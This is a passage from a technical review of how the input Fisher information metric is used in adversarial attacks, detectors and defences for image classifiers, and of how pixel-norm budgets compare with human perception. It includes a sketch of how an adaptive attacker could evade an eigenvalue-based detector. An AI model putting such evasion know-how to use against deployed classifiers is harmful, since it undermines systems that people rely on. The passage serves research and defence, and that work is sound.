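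The scale of the logits also affects the ranking. Suppose a linear classifier gives cat a probability of 0.99, dog 0.009 and lorry 0.001. One direction raises the dog logit relative to cat by 1 per unit of length, and a perpendicular direction raises the lorry logit by 4. The boundary with dog is 4.7 away and the boundary with lorry is 1.7 away. The eigenvalues are roughly 0.009 × 1² = 0.009 for the dog direction and 0.001 × 4² = 0.016 for the lorry direction, so the ranking correctly puts lorry first. If we multiply the logits by ten, both boundaries stay in place, but the probability of lorry falls far more than the probability of dog. The eigenvalue for the dog direction is then more than a hundred million times larger than the one for the lorry direction, so the ranking wrongly puts dog first.

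One can reply that the scale of the logits is not arbitrary if people use the probabilities. If a classifier assigns 99% probability to predictions that are correct 99% of the time, multiplying its logits by ten makes it more confident without making it more accurate. This justifies the metric for people who rely on the probabilities, since it measures changes in them, but people who need only the correct label have less reason to use it.

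Another reason Zhao and colleagues give is that the metric doesn't depend on how the network represents its function. Two networks with different architectures have the same G_x if they give the same probabilities at every input. This makes the metric suitable for comparing architectures, but the ordinary input gradient has the same property, because it too depends only on the function from inputs to probabilities.

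Changing the units of one input changes the Euclidean length of a step but not its Fisher length. Suppose w = (3, 4) and we record the second input in units ten times larger. The gradient of the score becomes (3, 40), and the spectral step points in the same direction. In the old units that direction is (3, 400), almost entirely along the second input. The spectral step therefore depends on the coordinates, as the plain gradient does, because its size is limited by Euclidean length. The natural gradient avoids this dependence where G_x has an inverse. For images, G_x has no inverse, and choosing among the many steps with equal Fisher length again requires a measure of the size of the pixel changes.

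## Attacks, detectors and defences that use the Fisher metric

The input Fisher metric may help to find adversarial examples, detect them or train against them, even if it doesn't explain them. To judge whether it helps, we need to compare each method that uses the metric with one that does the same job without it, and several of the published experiments don't make this comparison.

### The one-step spectral attack

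Zhao and colleagues tested their spectral step, which follows the top eigenvector of G_x, on three image classifiers: the small convolutional network LeNet-5 on MNIST handwritten digits, a shortened VGG network on CIFAR-10, and the much deeper ResNet-152 on ImageNet. They compared it with a step along the plain gradient of the loss. For each image and direction, they used a binary search to find the shortest step that changed the network's classification, measured in ℓ2 length with pixel values from 0 to 1.

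| Dataset | Mean shortest step, gradient | Mean shortest step, spectral | Images fooled, gradient | Images fooled, spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.80 | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |

The spectral step is 15% shorter on MNIST, 5% shorter on CIFAR-10 and 2% shorter on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for these means, so the ImageNet difference may be noise.

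The spectral step also takes more computation. A gradient step needs one backpropagation pass, but G_x depends on the gradient of log p for every class. On ImageNet, finding the top eigenvector by repeated multiplication took 48 seconds per image. Zhao and colleagues cut this to about 3 seconds by sampling roughly 200 classes according to their probabilities instead of summing over all 1,000.

The mathematics predicts small gaps like these if the network usually gives one wrong class a much higher probability than the others. The problem is then close to the two-class case, where both attacks follow the same line. Suppose a classifier gives cat, the correct answer, a probability of 0.99. One direction in the input raises the dog logit by 1 per unit of length, and a perpendicular direction raises the lorry logit at the same rate. If dog has a probability of 0.0099 and lorry 0.0001, both attacks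 reach the boundary with dog after a step of 4.61.

Now suppose dog has probability 0.006 and lorry 0.004. The gradient weights the two rivals in proportion to their probabilities, so it points 34 degrees away from the dog direction and requires a step of 6.14. The top eigenvector points almost exactly at dog and requires a step of 5.11. The gradient step is thus 20% longer, although the network is just as confident as before, because the gap depends on how the remaining 1% is divided between dog and lorry.

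But an attacker can target one rival class without a Fisher metric. Following the gradient of the dog logit minus the cat logit also gives a step of 5.11. Zhao and colleagues ran a single-class attack, but it chose the class at random, so it often targeted an unlikely one. A fairer control would target the class whose boundary seems nearest. Without that control, we can't tell whether the metric accounts for the 15% on MNIST.

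The advantage can also vanish when the network is unsure. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the same example, the two directions are 67 degrees apart, but a step of 0.61 along either one reaches the boundary with the dog class.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether spectral perturbations made for one network fool another. They used four MNIST networks, two with ordinary training and two with adversarial training against single gradient steps, and an ℓ2 budget of 2. Perturbations made for the ordinary networks fooled the adversarially trained ones 22.5% of the time on average, and the rate in the other direction was 80.5%. Zhao and colleagues say this asymmetry needs further investigation. It is hard to interpret because the adversarially trained networks also used a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU. All four networks failed on every perturbation made for them directly,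 so the adversarial training gave no protection against an attacker with full access at this budget.

### A second step, and a comparison with AutoAttack

A one-step spectral attack uses the metric only at the original image. Tron, Couëllan and Puechmorel (2024), in *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations*, add a second step to follow the curvature of the space. Their attack uses 60% of its ℓ2 budget to move along the metric's top eigenvector at the original image, recomputes the metric at the new point, and uses the remaining 40% to move along the top eigenvector there. It chooses the sign of the second step so that this step doesn't undo the first.

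They compared it with the one-step version and with AutoAttack, a standard test of claimed defences that combines four strong attacks, some of which take 100 steps. The table gives the percentage of test images on which each attack succeeded, for a four-layer ReLU network on MNIST and for a CIFAR-10 network.

| Dataset and ℓ2 budget | One spectral step | Two spectral steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
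| MNIST, 0.5 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| MNIST, 1.5 | 61.4 | 66.6 | 71.6 |
| MNIST, 3.0 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.6 | 80.9 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 91.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.8 | 95.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 |

Tron and colleagues state in their abstract that the two-step attack is more efficient than both rivals at every budget. It does beat or tie the one-step attack at every budget, but AutoAttack is ahead at all the middle budgets, by up to about five points on the ReLU network. They acknowledge this when discussing the MNIST results and argue that comparing two steps with a hundred is unfair to the two-step attack, which is reasonable if the aim is to find adversarial examples with little computation. With ten classes, computing the matrices for two spectral steps takes about twenty runs of backpropagation, far fewer than AutoAttack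 needs. The advantage shrinks as classes are added, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require about 2,000 runs.

The two-step attack's lead at the smallest budgets is odd. The network is closest to linear over short distances, so a hundred-step search should find whatever a two-step search can. The difference may come from how the experiment ran or counted the attacks rather than from the geometry.

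Tron and colleagues attribute the gain from the second step to curvature. The paper derives a formula that contains the curvature tensor, but the algorithm only recomputes the eigenvector and never computes the tensor. Recomputing an ordinary gradient also strengthens an attack, as Mądry and colleagues found, so the gain of up to about five points over one spectral step doesn't show that the Fisher metric contributes anything. The paper lacks a control for this, which would be two plain gradient steps with the same 60–40 split of the budget.

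The split also leaves part of the budget unused when the two steps point in different directions. If they are at right angles, the distance from the original image is √(0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.72 of the budget. The attack would do better if it rescaled its result to the full length or took a longer second step.

### Attacking through queries

The zeroth-order natural gradient attack of Pu Zhao and colleagues (a different group from the one that designed the spectral step) is a *black-box* attack, with access only to the network's output probabilities. Each query may cost money or raise suspicion, so a good attack uses few of them. This one estimates gradients by querying the network at the current image and at R nearby points in random directions, so each update takes R + 1 queries.

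The attack then applies a damped natural gradient step. Instead of the full matrix G_x it uses hhᵀ, where h is the gradient of log p for the correct label only. This is the "empirical" Fisher matrix for a single example. The inverse of hhᵀ + γI has a simple form, so the step is

(1/γ) [ g − h (hᵀg) / (γ + ‖h‖²) ]

where g is the gradient of the attack's loss. The formula multiplies the part of g along h by γ/(γ + ‖h‖²), leaves the rest of g alone, and divides everything by γ.

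In a linear two-class model with weights of length 5, the vector h has length 5(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. With γ = 0.01, the factor is 0.8 when p = 0.99 and 0.0016 when p = 0.5, so the attack's steps are 500 times shorter near the decision boundary than where the network is confident. With two classes, or nearly two, the direction is again the plain gradient's, and the Fisher matrix only adjusts the step size. With more classes, it can also change the direction.

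Pu Zhao and colleagues report that their attack needs significantly fewer queries than leading black-box attacks. The fast convergence of natural gradient descent in training motivated their work, and they describe sensitivity to settings such as the learning rate as a weakness of first-order methods. An adaptive step size alone would address that weakness, so isolating the effect of the metric would require a comparison with a plain gradient attack that uses a well-tuned step-size schedule.

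They chose the single-label matrix because it requires no extra queries, but the full matrix wouldn't require any either. In their threat model, every query returns the probabilities of all the classes, so the same R + 1 queries yield an estimate of the gradient for each class. The attacker would need more computation and memory. Using the full matrix would also show whether the weights that distinguish the true Fisher metric from the empirical one matter for an attack.

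### Detecting attacked images by their eigenvalues

The top eigenvalue of G_x tends to be large near a decision boundary, and many attacks stop soon after crossing one. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a random forest on the eigenvalues to separate attacked images from a mixture of clean images and images with random noise.

They scored the detector by its *AUC*, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 50%. The table compares the eigenvalue detector with one that combines two earlier measures, kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty.

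| Attack | MNIST, eigenvalues | MNIST, earlier measures | CIFAR-10, eigenvalues | CIFAR-10, earlier measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 96.1 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 76.4 |
| One step towards a random class | 98.5 | 95.8 | 93.7 | 94.5 |
| Repeated gradient steps | 99.1 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| Optimisation-based search | 95.7 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 93.8 |
| Spectral step | 93.1 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 93.5 |

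The eigenvalues do better in nine of the ten comparisons, in several of them by a wide margin. They do worst on CIFAR-10 against a single gradient step, the simplest attack in the list.

Some details suggest caution about the exact figures. The detector uses the top 20 eigenvalues, but with ten classes at most nine can be nonzero, so at least eleven of the features contain only numerical error. In a second MNIST experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the detector on one attack and tested it on another. The AUC stayed between 89% and 99%, which is encouraging for detecting unanticipated attacks. But when tested on spectral steps, a detector trained on the same kind of step scored 89.7%, while one trained on steps towards a random class scored 98.6%. The first experiment gave 93.1% for spectral steps. This much variation makes small differences in the table hard to interpret.

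A harder test is an *adaptive attack*, in which the attacker knows about the detector and tries to fool both it and the network. Zhao and colleagues cite two 2017 papers by Carlini and Wagner as suggesting that some changes to the attacker's objective can bypass existing detection methods. The methods they list just before this include kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty, the two measures their detector outperforms. They report no adaptive attack on their detector. Training it on one attack and testing it on another is not a substitute, because none of the five attacks takes the eigenvalues into account.

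In the linear two-class model, an adaptive attacker could evade the detector by moving the input well past the boundary. With weights of length 5, a clean input with p = 0.99 has a top eigenvalue of 0.25 and lies 0.92 from the boundary. An attack that stops at the boundary raises the eigenvalue to 6.25, which is easy to spot. If the attacker continues for another 0.92, the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99 and the eigenvalue returns to 0.25, so the detector can't distinguish this point from the clean one. Evasion requires twice the perturbation in this model, so the detector has some value if the perturbation budget is tight.

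In a real network, the attacker would have to search for a perturbation that yields a wrong answer and keeps the eigenvalues in their usual range. Moving as far as possible past the boundary may not work, because a random forest can flag unusually low eigenvalues as well as unusually high ones. The attacker could instead add a penalty to the loss for eigenvalues outside the usual range. G_x is differentiable wherever the gradients are, though for a ReLU network the attacker might need a smooth substitute. It would take experiments to find out how much larger the perturbation would have to be.

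### Training against large eigenvalues

Defences that use the metric try to make a network's output less sensitive to its input, but they can fail if the sensitivity disappears only at the training images. For example, the outputs of Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated networks hardly change over long stretches of the input space. Critics later objected that saturation causes *gradient masking*, meaning that it hides the gradient from an attacker without moving the decision boundary.

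Rounding can then make the loss gradient exactly zero, as in the earlier example with enlarged logits. With the 32-bit numbers that many networks use, this happens in a two-class network at a score of about 17.

Pu Zhao and colleagues describe two attacks that can reveal gradient masking because they don't use the network's gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network on the target's outputs and attacks the substitute. In a boundary attack, the attacker starts from an input that the network already misclassifies and takes a random walk along the boundary towards the original image. If either attack finds small perturbations where a gradient attack finds none, the defence has only hidden the gradient. A failed transfer attack is weaker evidence against masking, since the substitute may be a poor copy.

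Shen and colleagues (2019) proposed suppressing the top eigenvalue during training. According to Tron and colleagues, they do so by adding the trace of G_x to the loss. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so with ten classes it is at least as large as the top eigenvalue and at most nine times as large. It is also easier to compute:

trace of G_x = Σᵢ pᵢ ‖∇log pᵢ‖²

This requires one gradient per class and no search for eigenvectors.

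However, training can lower this penalty by making the network more confident, without moving the decision boundary. In the linear two-class model, the trace is ‖w‖²p(1 − p). If a training input is correctly classified with a score above about 2.4, where p is about 0.92, multiplying w by a number greater than one lowers both the trace and the cross-entropy loss. Below that score, the penalty discourages larger weights, as intended.

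A network can also lower a penalty on the ordinary loss gradient by becoming more confident, because that gradient vanishes as p approaches 1. Adversarial training avoids this by computing the loss at the perturbed image. If the perturbation has crossed the boundary, a more confident network has a larger loss there, so extra confidence no longer helps. A defence based on the trace needs to be tested against strong attacks, because a fall in the eigenvalues after training may only reflect higher confidence.

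In a doctoral thesis, Shi Garrier (2024) instead adds a regularisation term that pushes the network towards a *local isometry*, a map that preserves lengths, with Euclidean length on the input and Fisher length on the output. For images, this can hold only in some directions, since most directions in the input have Fisher length zero. Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye (2024) therefore use the name "partial isometry" in a related article.

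Unlike the trace penalty, an isometry condition also rules out regions that are too flat. A network with greatly enlarged logits violates the condition near the training images, where a step has almost no Fisher length, and at the decision boundary, where the same step has too much.

The condition can even guarantee that small perturbations will not change the network's answer. With two classes, any path from p = 0.99 to the decision boundary has a Fisher length of at least 1.37. If no step in the surrounding region has a Fisher length greater than its Euclidean length, the path's Euclidean length in pixel space is also at least 1.37, so no smaller ℓ2 perturbation can change the answer. The largest radius this argument can guarantee is π/2, or about 1.57, for an input that the network classifies with complete certainty. If the Fisher length of each step were at most half its Euclidean length,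 both figures would double.

For comparison, the mean shortest spectral perturbation of an ordinarily trained LeNet-5 on MNIST was 1.80, though many digits have much closer boundaries. The method's guarantee requires the condition to hold everywhere within the radius, but a training algorithm can check it only at a limited number of points, and the network could still change abruptly between them. Whether the network approaches the guarantee therefore depends on how well the isometry holds away from the training images. Shi Garrier evaluated the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as a defence against ℓ2 attacks.

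### The top eigenvalue as a robustness score

Strong attacks take a lot of computation, and the result depends on the attack, so it would be useful to estimate a network's robustness from the metric itself. Zhao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that this is possible. For 800 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they plotted the size of the smallest perturbation that fooled the network against the logarithm of the metric's largest eigenvalue. The points fell roughly along a straight line, with smaller perturbations at larger eigenvalues.

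The softmax function by itself produces such a line. For a confident two-class linear model, p(1 − p) is approximately e^(−s), where s is the score, and s equals ‖w‖ times the distance r to the boundary. The eigenvalue λ = ‖w‖²p(1 − p) therefore satisfies

log λ ≈ 2 log ‖w‖ − ‖w‖ r

which is a straight line in r. With ‖w‖ = 5, an input at a distance of 0.92 has an eigenvalue of 0.25, and one twice as far away has an eigenvalue of about 0.0025. Within a single network, then, the eigenvalue can rank images by vulnerability, but the score would give the same ranking in this model. Between networks, ‖w‖ changes, and so do the slope and the height of the line.

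Zhang and colleagues compare networks. They average the top eigenvalue, or its reciprocal, over 500 images, a number they chose because the calculation is slow. They then compare the results with the success rates of two 20-step attacks. One is projected gradient descent (PGD) with a budget of 8/255, and the other is the Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for a small successful perturbation. They present the score as a diagnostic tool to complement attacks.

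In their first test, Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet18 with one adversarially trained against the CW attack. The mean eigenvalue fell by 66%, close to the 68% fall in the CW attack's success rate. But PGD still succeeded on 87% of images, a fall of only 13%. They explain that training against CW didn't carry over to PGD. That is plausible, but it means that the eigenvalue, which is supposed not to depend on the attack, fell in line with the success rate of the attack used in training and didn't reflect most of the remaining vulnerability to PGD.

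They then compared four architectures on CIFAR-10. A lower mean eigenvalue and a higher mean reciprocal both indicate greater robustness.

| Network | CW success | PGD success | Mean eigenvalue | Mean reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 54.6% | 94.8% | 2.18 | 5.16 |
| ResNet18 | 23.0% | 89.2% | 0.77 | 124.61 |
| ViT-B-16 | 39.4% | 97.0% | 0.61 | 77.36 |
| VGG16 | 14.3% | 56.0% | 0.09 | 97,685.6 |

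The mean reciprocal puts the four networks in the same order as the CW attack does. With only four networks, a random order would match one time in 24. The mean eigenvalue, the other version of the score, swaps ResNet18 and ViT-B-16. Neither version matches the order under PGD, which was most successful against ViT-B-16.

The table also conflicts with the paper's theory. Zhang and colleagues use upper bounds on how much each layer can amplify a change to predict that DenseNet121 is the least robust, followed by VGG16, ResNet18 and ViT-B-16. They call the results largely consistent with this prediction. DenseNet121 is the least robust by both scores, but VGG16, predicted to be the second least robust, is the most robust by every measure in the table. A network can have a higher upper bound than another and still be less sensitive, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that weights, training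 and data can change the order.

An appendix to the same paper gives another set of reciprocals for CIFAR-10: 11.44 for ViT-B-16, 9.61 for ResNet18, 1.40 for DenseNet121 and 1.04 for VGG16. VGG16 ranks best in the main table and worst in this one, and its two scores differ by a factor of more than 90,000. The networks in the main table seem to have been trained adversarially, since Zhang and colleagues discount its PGD column on the grounds that training used a different attack. If the appendix uses ordinary networks, training has reversed VGG16's position, and a ranking of architectures is a poor guide to a particular trained network.

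The huge value for VGG16 also shows how sensitive the mean reciprocal is to very small eigenvalues. The reciprocal of VGG16's mean eigenvalue is only about 11, but a single image among the 500 with an eigenvalue of 2 × 10⁻⁸ would raise the mean reciprocal to about 100,000. In the linear model with weights of length 5, the eigenvalue is that small at a score of about 21. A few very confident predictions could therefore decide the ranking.

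The mean eigenvalue and the mean reciprocal eigenvalue can also give conflicting robustness rankings across datasets. For ResNet18, medical images have the largest mean eigenvalue of three datasets (5.95), which would imply the least robustness. They also have the largest mean reciprocal (36.28), which would imply the most. Results from the CW attack match the ranking by reciprocal, with a success rate of 37% on medical images, compared with 62% on CIFAR-100 and 95% on ImageNet.

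For individual images, Zhang and colleagues report correlation coefficients of 0.80 to 0.90 between the reciprocal eigenvalue and a robustness measure based on the local Lipschitz constant. They estimate that constant from the length of the network's gradient, and the eigenvalue is computed from the same gradient, so a high correlation is unsurprising. It doesn't show how well either quantity predicts a successful attack.

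The score is also slow to compute. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, it took about three times as long as PGD on the same 500 images. Zhang and colleagues also offer a black-box version that tests the network's response in random directions, but for the medical images it gives a score of 0.0056, compared with 5.95 for the original version. Each of their images has 150,528 values, and a random direction in a space that large is almost perpendicular to the top eigenvector. The black-box version therefore measures sensitivity to noise, which can be low in a network that is highly vulnerable to attack.

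A simpler candidate is the gap between the top two logits divided by the length of that gap's gradient with respect to the input. In the linear two-class model, this ratio equals the distance to the boundary, 0.92 in the example, and multiplying the logits by ten does not change it. For a deep network it is only an estimate, since the gradient can change on the way to the boundary. The ratio needs no Fisher matrix, and Zhang and colleagues do not include it among the six measures they compare.

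## Which perturbations count as small: pixel norms and human perception

Nearly all the experiments described so far limited perturbations by a pixel norm, usually ℓ2 or ℓ∞, even when the Fisher metric determined the attack's direction. Whether such a limit is suitable depends on how people perceive the perturbed images it allows.

### What a budget has to do

A measure of size has to meet two requirements. Every perturbation within the budget should leave the correct label unchanged (label preservation), because otherwise adversarial training teaches the classifier wrong labels. The budget should also include the changes that people would overlook (coverage). Without coverage, a classifier can withstand every permitted attack and still fail on a photograph tilted by a few degrees. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) express similar requirements as logical conditions in *On the Suitability of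 Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, where a small distance should be both sufficient and necessary for two images to look alike.

It is hard to find one budget that both preserves every label and covers every change, although a budget of zero meets the first requirement and an unlimited budget meets the second.

People can also notice a change that doesn't affect how they label the image, such as a sticker on a stop sign. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, therefore distinguish two threat models. The unrestricted model allows any image that people and the classifier label differently, while the perceptual model allows only changes that people can't see. They regard small ℓp budgets as covering parts of the perceptual model.

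### How large some small changes are

A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, three per pixel, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the sizes of five changes. One of its measures is ℓ0, the number of values that change. Researchers often treat ℓ0 as a norm, although doubling a change doesn't double this number. When an image moves sideways, we repeat its edge column to fill the gap.

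| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One value goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A smooth ramp from black to white moves by one pixel | 2,976 | 96 | 1.76 | 0.032 |
| A black half next to a white half moves by one pixel | 96 | 96 | 9.80 | 1 |
| Black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, move by one pixel | 2,976 | 2,976 | 54.6 | 1 |

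The last three rows all describe a movement of one pixel, which is hard to see, but the ℓ2 sizes range from 1.76 to 54.6 because they depend on how much neighbouring pixels differ. The size for the ramp is about the same as for the usual budget of 8/255, while the size for the stripes is close to the maximum possible, 55.4.

Photographs fall between these cases. Sharif and colleagues measured slight rotations and shifts of two 32×32 photographs from earlier work, where a network took a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. The changes had an ℓ2 size of at least 15.83 and an ℓ∞ size of at least 0.87. No ℓ∞ budget can include them and preserve labels, because a budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn every image into the same grey. An ℓ2 budget of 15.83 is little better, since it would let an attacker change a third of the image by half the full range.

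Every ℓp norm depends only on how much the pixel values change, not on where they change, so choosing a different p doesn't solve the problem. Brightening a whole photograph by 8/255 has the same norm as a fast gradient sign method perturbation that raises some values and lowers others by 8/255. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that networks hardened against ℓ∞ perturbations still fail on small rotations and shifts, and argues that no single, simply defined type of perturbation is likely to be enough.

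### When people change their answer

Small rotations show that ℓp budgets exclude some changes that people would consider small. Sharif and colleagues tested whether changes within these budgets can also alter what people see. They ran three online studies, one per norm, with 399 participants in total. Each participant labelled 25 images from a single set, so nobody compared an altered image with its original. One set contained unaltered images, another contained ordinary adversarial examples, and a third contained images with changes of similar size meant to mislead people as well as the network.

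| Norm and images | Size of change | Unaltered | Meant to fool the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, handwritten digits | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages measure how often people gave the correct original label. For the digits, a researcher redrew each image by hand, changing about 35 of its 784 pixels on average. For the photographs, the attack raised SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images look, in one set and lowered it in the other.

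The result for digits is the clearest. Participants who saw the altered digits were about as confident in their answers as those who saw the originals (4.19 out of 5, against 4.47), so they apparently saw a different digit. Confidence fell to about 3 for the photographs meant to fool people, so many participants may have been unable to tell what the picture showed, which is a weaker failure than a change of label. The perturbation budgets were also large (an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 is about three times 8/255), and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower thresholds might be safe.

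Distances between unaltered digits support the same conclusion. Goodfellow's lecture slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) list a 7 and a 9 that are 3.21 apart in ℓ2. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel of a digit by 0.25 leaves it readable, but this change has an ℓ2 norm of 7.0. An ℓ2 budget large enough to include such noise around the 7 therefore also includes the 9. In ℓ∞, the noise is smaller than the difference between the two digits (0.25 versus 0.996), as it is to a human reader. Goodfellow presents this kind of comparison as a reason to avoid ℓ2.

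The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo on larger photographs. They adversarially trained networks, then searched for perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to 30 that would change the networks' answers. On a 224×224 colour image, a perturbation of size 30 typically changes each value by 0.08. Two different ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The perturbations also changed the judgements of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random perturbations of the same size did not. Two changes with the same ℓ2 size can therefore differ in whether they preserve the label.

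### Networks that ignore changes they should notice

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies *invariance adversarial examples*, which are small changes that alter the correct label while the network's answer stays the same. It shows that a budget containing label-changing perturbations, besides making a test unreliable, rewards networks for this mistake.

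To make them for handwritten digits, they took an image, searched the dataset for digits of other classes, and allowed small rotations and shifts to bring each one closer to the original. They used the nearest match to decide what to change. They also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one.

| Budget | Labels changed, automatic | Labels changed, by hand |
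|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

These results are less surprising given how much a budget of 0.4 allows. Ink has a value near 1 and blank paper a value near 0, so an attacker can fade ink to 0.6 and darken paper to 0.4, which reduces the contrast between them from 1 to 0.2. Faint new strokes can then be comparable in darkness to the old ones. An automatic ℓ0 attack changed even more labels, 55%, by altering about 26 pixels.

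Tramèr and colleagues ran these images through a network proven to classify 87% of test digits correctly under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On their 100 automatically generated examples at that budget, the network kept the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it matched 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the original label even for images that people would label differently.

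If, as the hand-edited images suggest, 88% of digits have a label-changing perturbation within 0.4, a classifier that always agreed with people could keep the original label on at most 12% of digits under attack. A certified score of 87% is then evidence that the network's label stays the same when it should change.

On the label-changing examples within 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained to that budget never did. Those percentages come from few images, since the automatic attack changed only 21 labels out of 100. But Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the budget rose.

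A network can do this and still score well on the test set because the standard digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the set may contain no faded or half-altered ones. Some crude features also work well on such uniform data. One example from Tramèr and colleagues is the number of pixels brighter than one half, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well and barely responds to ℓ∞ changes. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made networks agree with people more often, though networks trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed less often than an undefended one.

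Photographs have the same problem in principle. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 size 19. A change of that size can shift every color value by 0.5 in a patch of about 22×22 pixels, or 1% of a 224×224 image, so it could replace the object in any photograph where the object is that small. They also cite an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 that made a cat look like a shower-curtain print.

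### Why researchers still use pixel norms

Pixel norms can be useful even if they are a poor theory of perception, because a program can quickly check whether one image lies within 8/255 of another. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that no program can check the general definition of an adversarial example, which depends on how an image looks to people. With a pixel norm, research groups can run the same test and compare their results, and mathematicians can prove things about every image within the chosen distance. A network that fails on a change nobody can see has a real fault, so a small ℓp budget is a precise minimum test, but passing it doesn't show that the network can handle rotations.

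This defence allows for poor coverage, but it still requires that perturbations within the budget preserve the label. That seems to hold at 8/255 on colour photographs, since the human studies above that changed people's answers used considerably larger perturbations. It fails at 0.3, a standard budget for handwritten digits, because at least a fifth of the test images have a perturbation within that budget that changes the label for people. A model with a perfect robustness score would therefore misclassify those perturbed images.

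Tramèr and colleagues add that even training with an ℓ∞ budget below 0.1 made networks worse at recognising label-changing images further away. This suggests that training to pass the minimum test has side effects, though it doesn't count against the test itself, because those images lie outside its budget.

*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares perturbations across values of p, and *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) concerns how much ℓ1 attacks depend on large changes to a few pixels.

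### Moving brightness around

One way to count small shifts as small perturbations is to measure how far brightness moves instead of how much each pixel changes. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, use the same Wasserstein distance as the Wasserstein natural gradient, but apply it to the image itself. They scale the brightness values to sum to 1, and moving a fraction m of the brightness by r pixels counts as a distance of mr.

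In a 32×32 image with a white half next to a black half, shifting the white area one pixel into the black moves all the brightness by one pixel, a Wasserstein distance of 1, if black fills the gap. Fading the image by 8/255, so that white becomes slightly grey and black slightly lighter, moves 3.1% of the brightness an average of 16 pixels, a distance of 0.5. The shift is 32 times as large as the fade in the ℓ∞ norm, but only twice as large in Wasserstein distance.

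Wong and colleagues attacked networks by taking sign steps and projecting the result back into the Wasserstein budget. An exact projection is too slow, so they solved a smoothed version of the problem and let brightness move only within a 5×5 neighbourhood. The attack cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% with a budget of 0.1, which allows 10% of the brightness to move by one pixel. On handwritten digits, it succeeded half the time with a budget of 0.5 and 94% of the time with a budget of 1, which is enough to move the whole digit by one pixel.

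Adversarial training with this attack raised accuracy to 76% at a budget of 0.1, with 80.7% on clean images. The 76% is probably too high, because the attack was substantially weaker than it could have been. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) computed the exact distances of images that the approximate projection returned and found them much smaller than the budget allowed.

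The accuracy of a network with a guarantee against ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255 dropped only from 66% to 61%, so some of its robustness carried over to Wasserstein changes. Guarantees against Wasserstein changes are harder to prove. Many methods compute the range of values that each pixel can take and track those ranges through the network. In a 32×32 image, a typical pixel holds about a thousandth of the brightness, so moving all of it to a neighbouring pixel adds only 0.001 to the Wasserstein distance. A limit of 0.1 therefore lets any pixel go dark, though not all of them at once, and the ranges become too wide to prove anything.

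The Wasserstein distance covers small shifts better than ℓp norms do, but it can also leave out other slight changes. Wong and colleagues move brightness only within each colour channel, so their perturbations can't include a slight tint over the whole picture. A perturbation within their limit might also change the correct label. If closing the loops of a 3 to make an 8 meant moving a tenth of the ink by five pixels, the distance would be 0.5, well below the largest limit of 2 in their tests on digits. They measured the networks' accuracy and not people's judgements, so their results don't show how often perturbations within the limit change the digit people see.

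### Distances taken from a network's features

Another approach is to let a neural network supply the distance. LPIPS, which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, passes both images through an image classifier and compares the activity inside it. Let φ(x) be the list of all the activations in the network's internal layers, after a normalisation that keeps any one layer from dominating. Laidlaw and colleagues use the distance

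d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

with the ordinary ℓ2 norm on the right. (The original version also has weights fitted to human judgements.)

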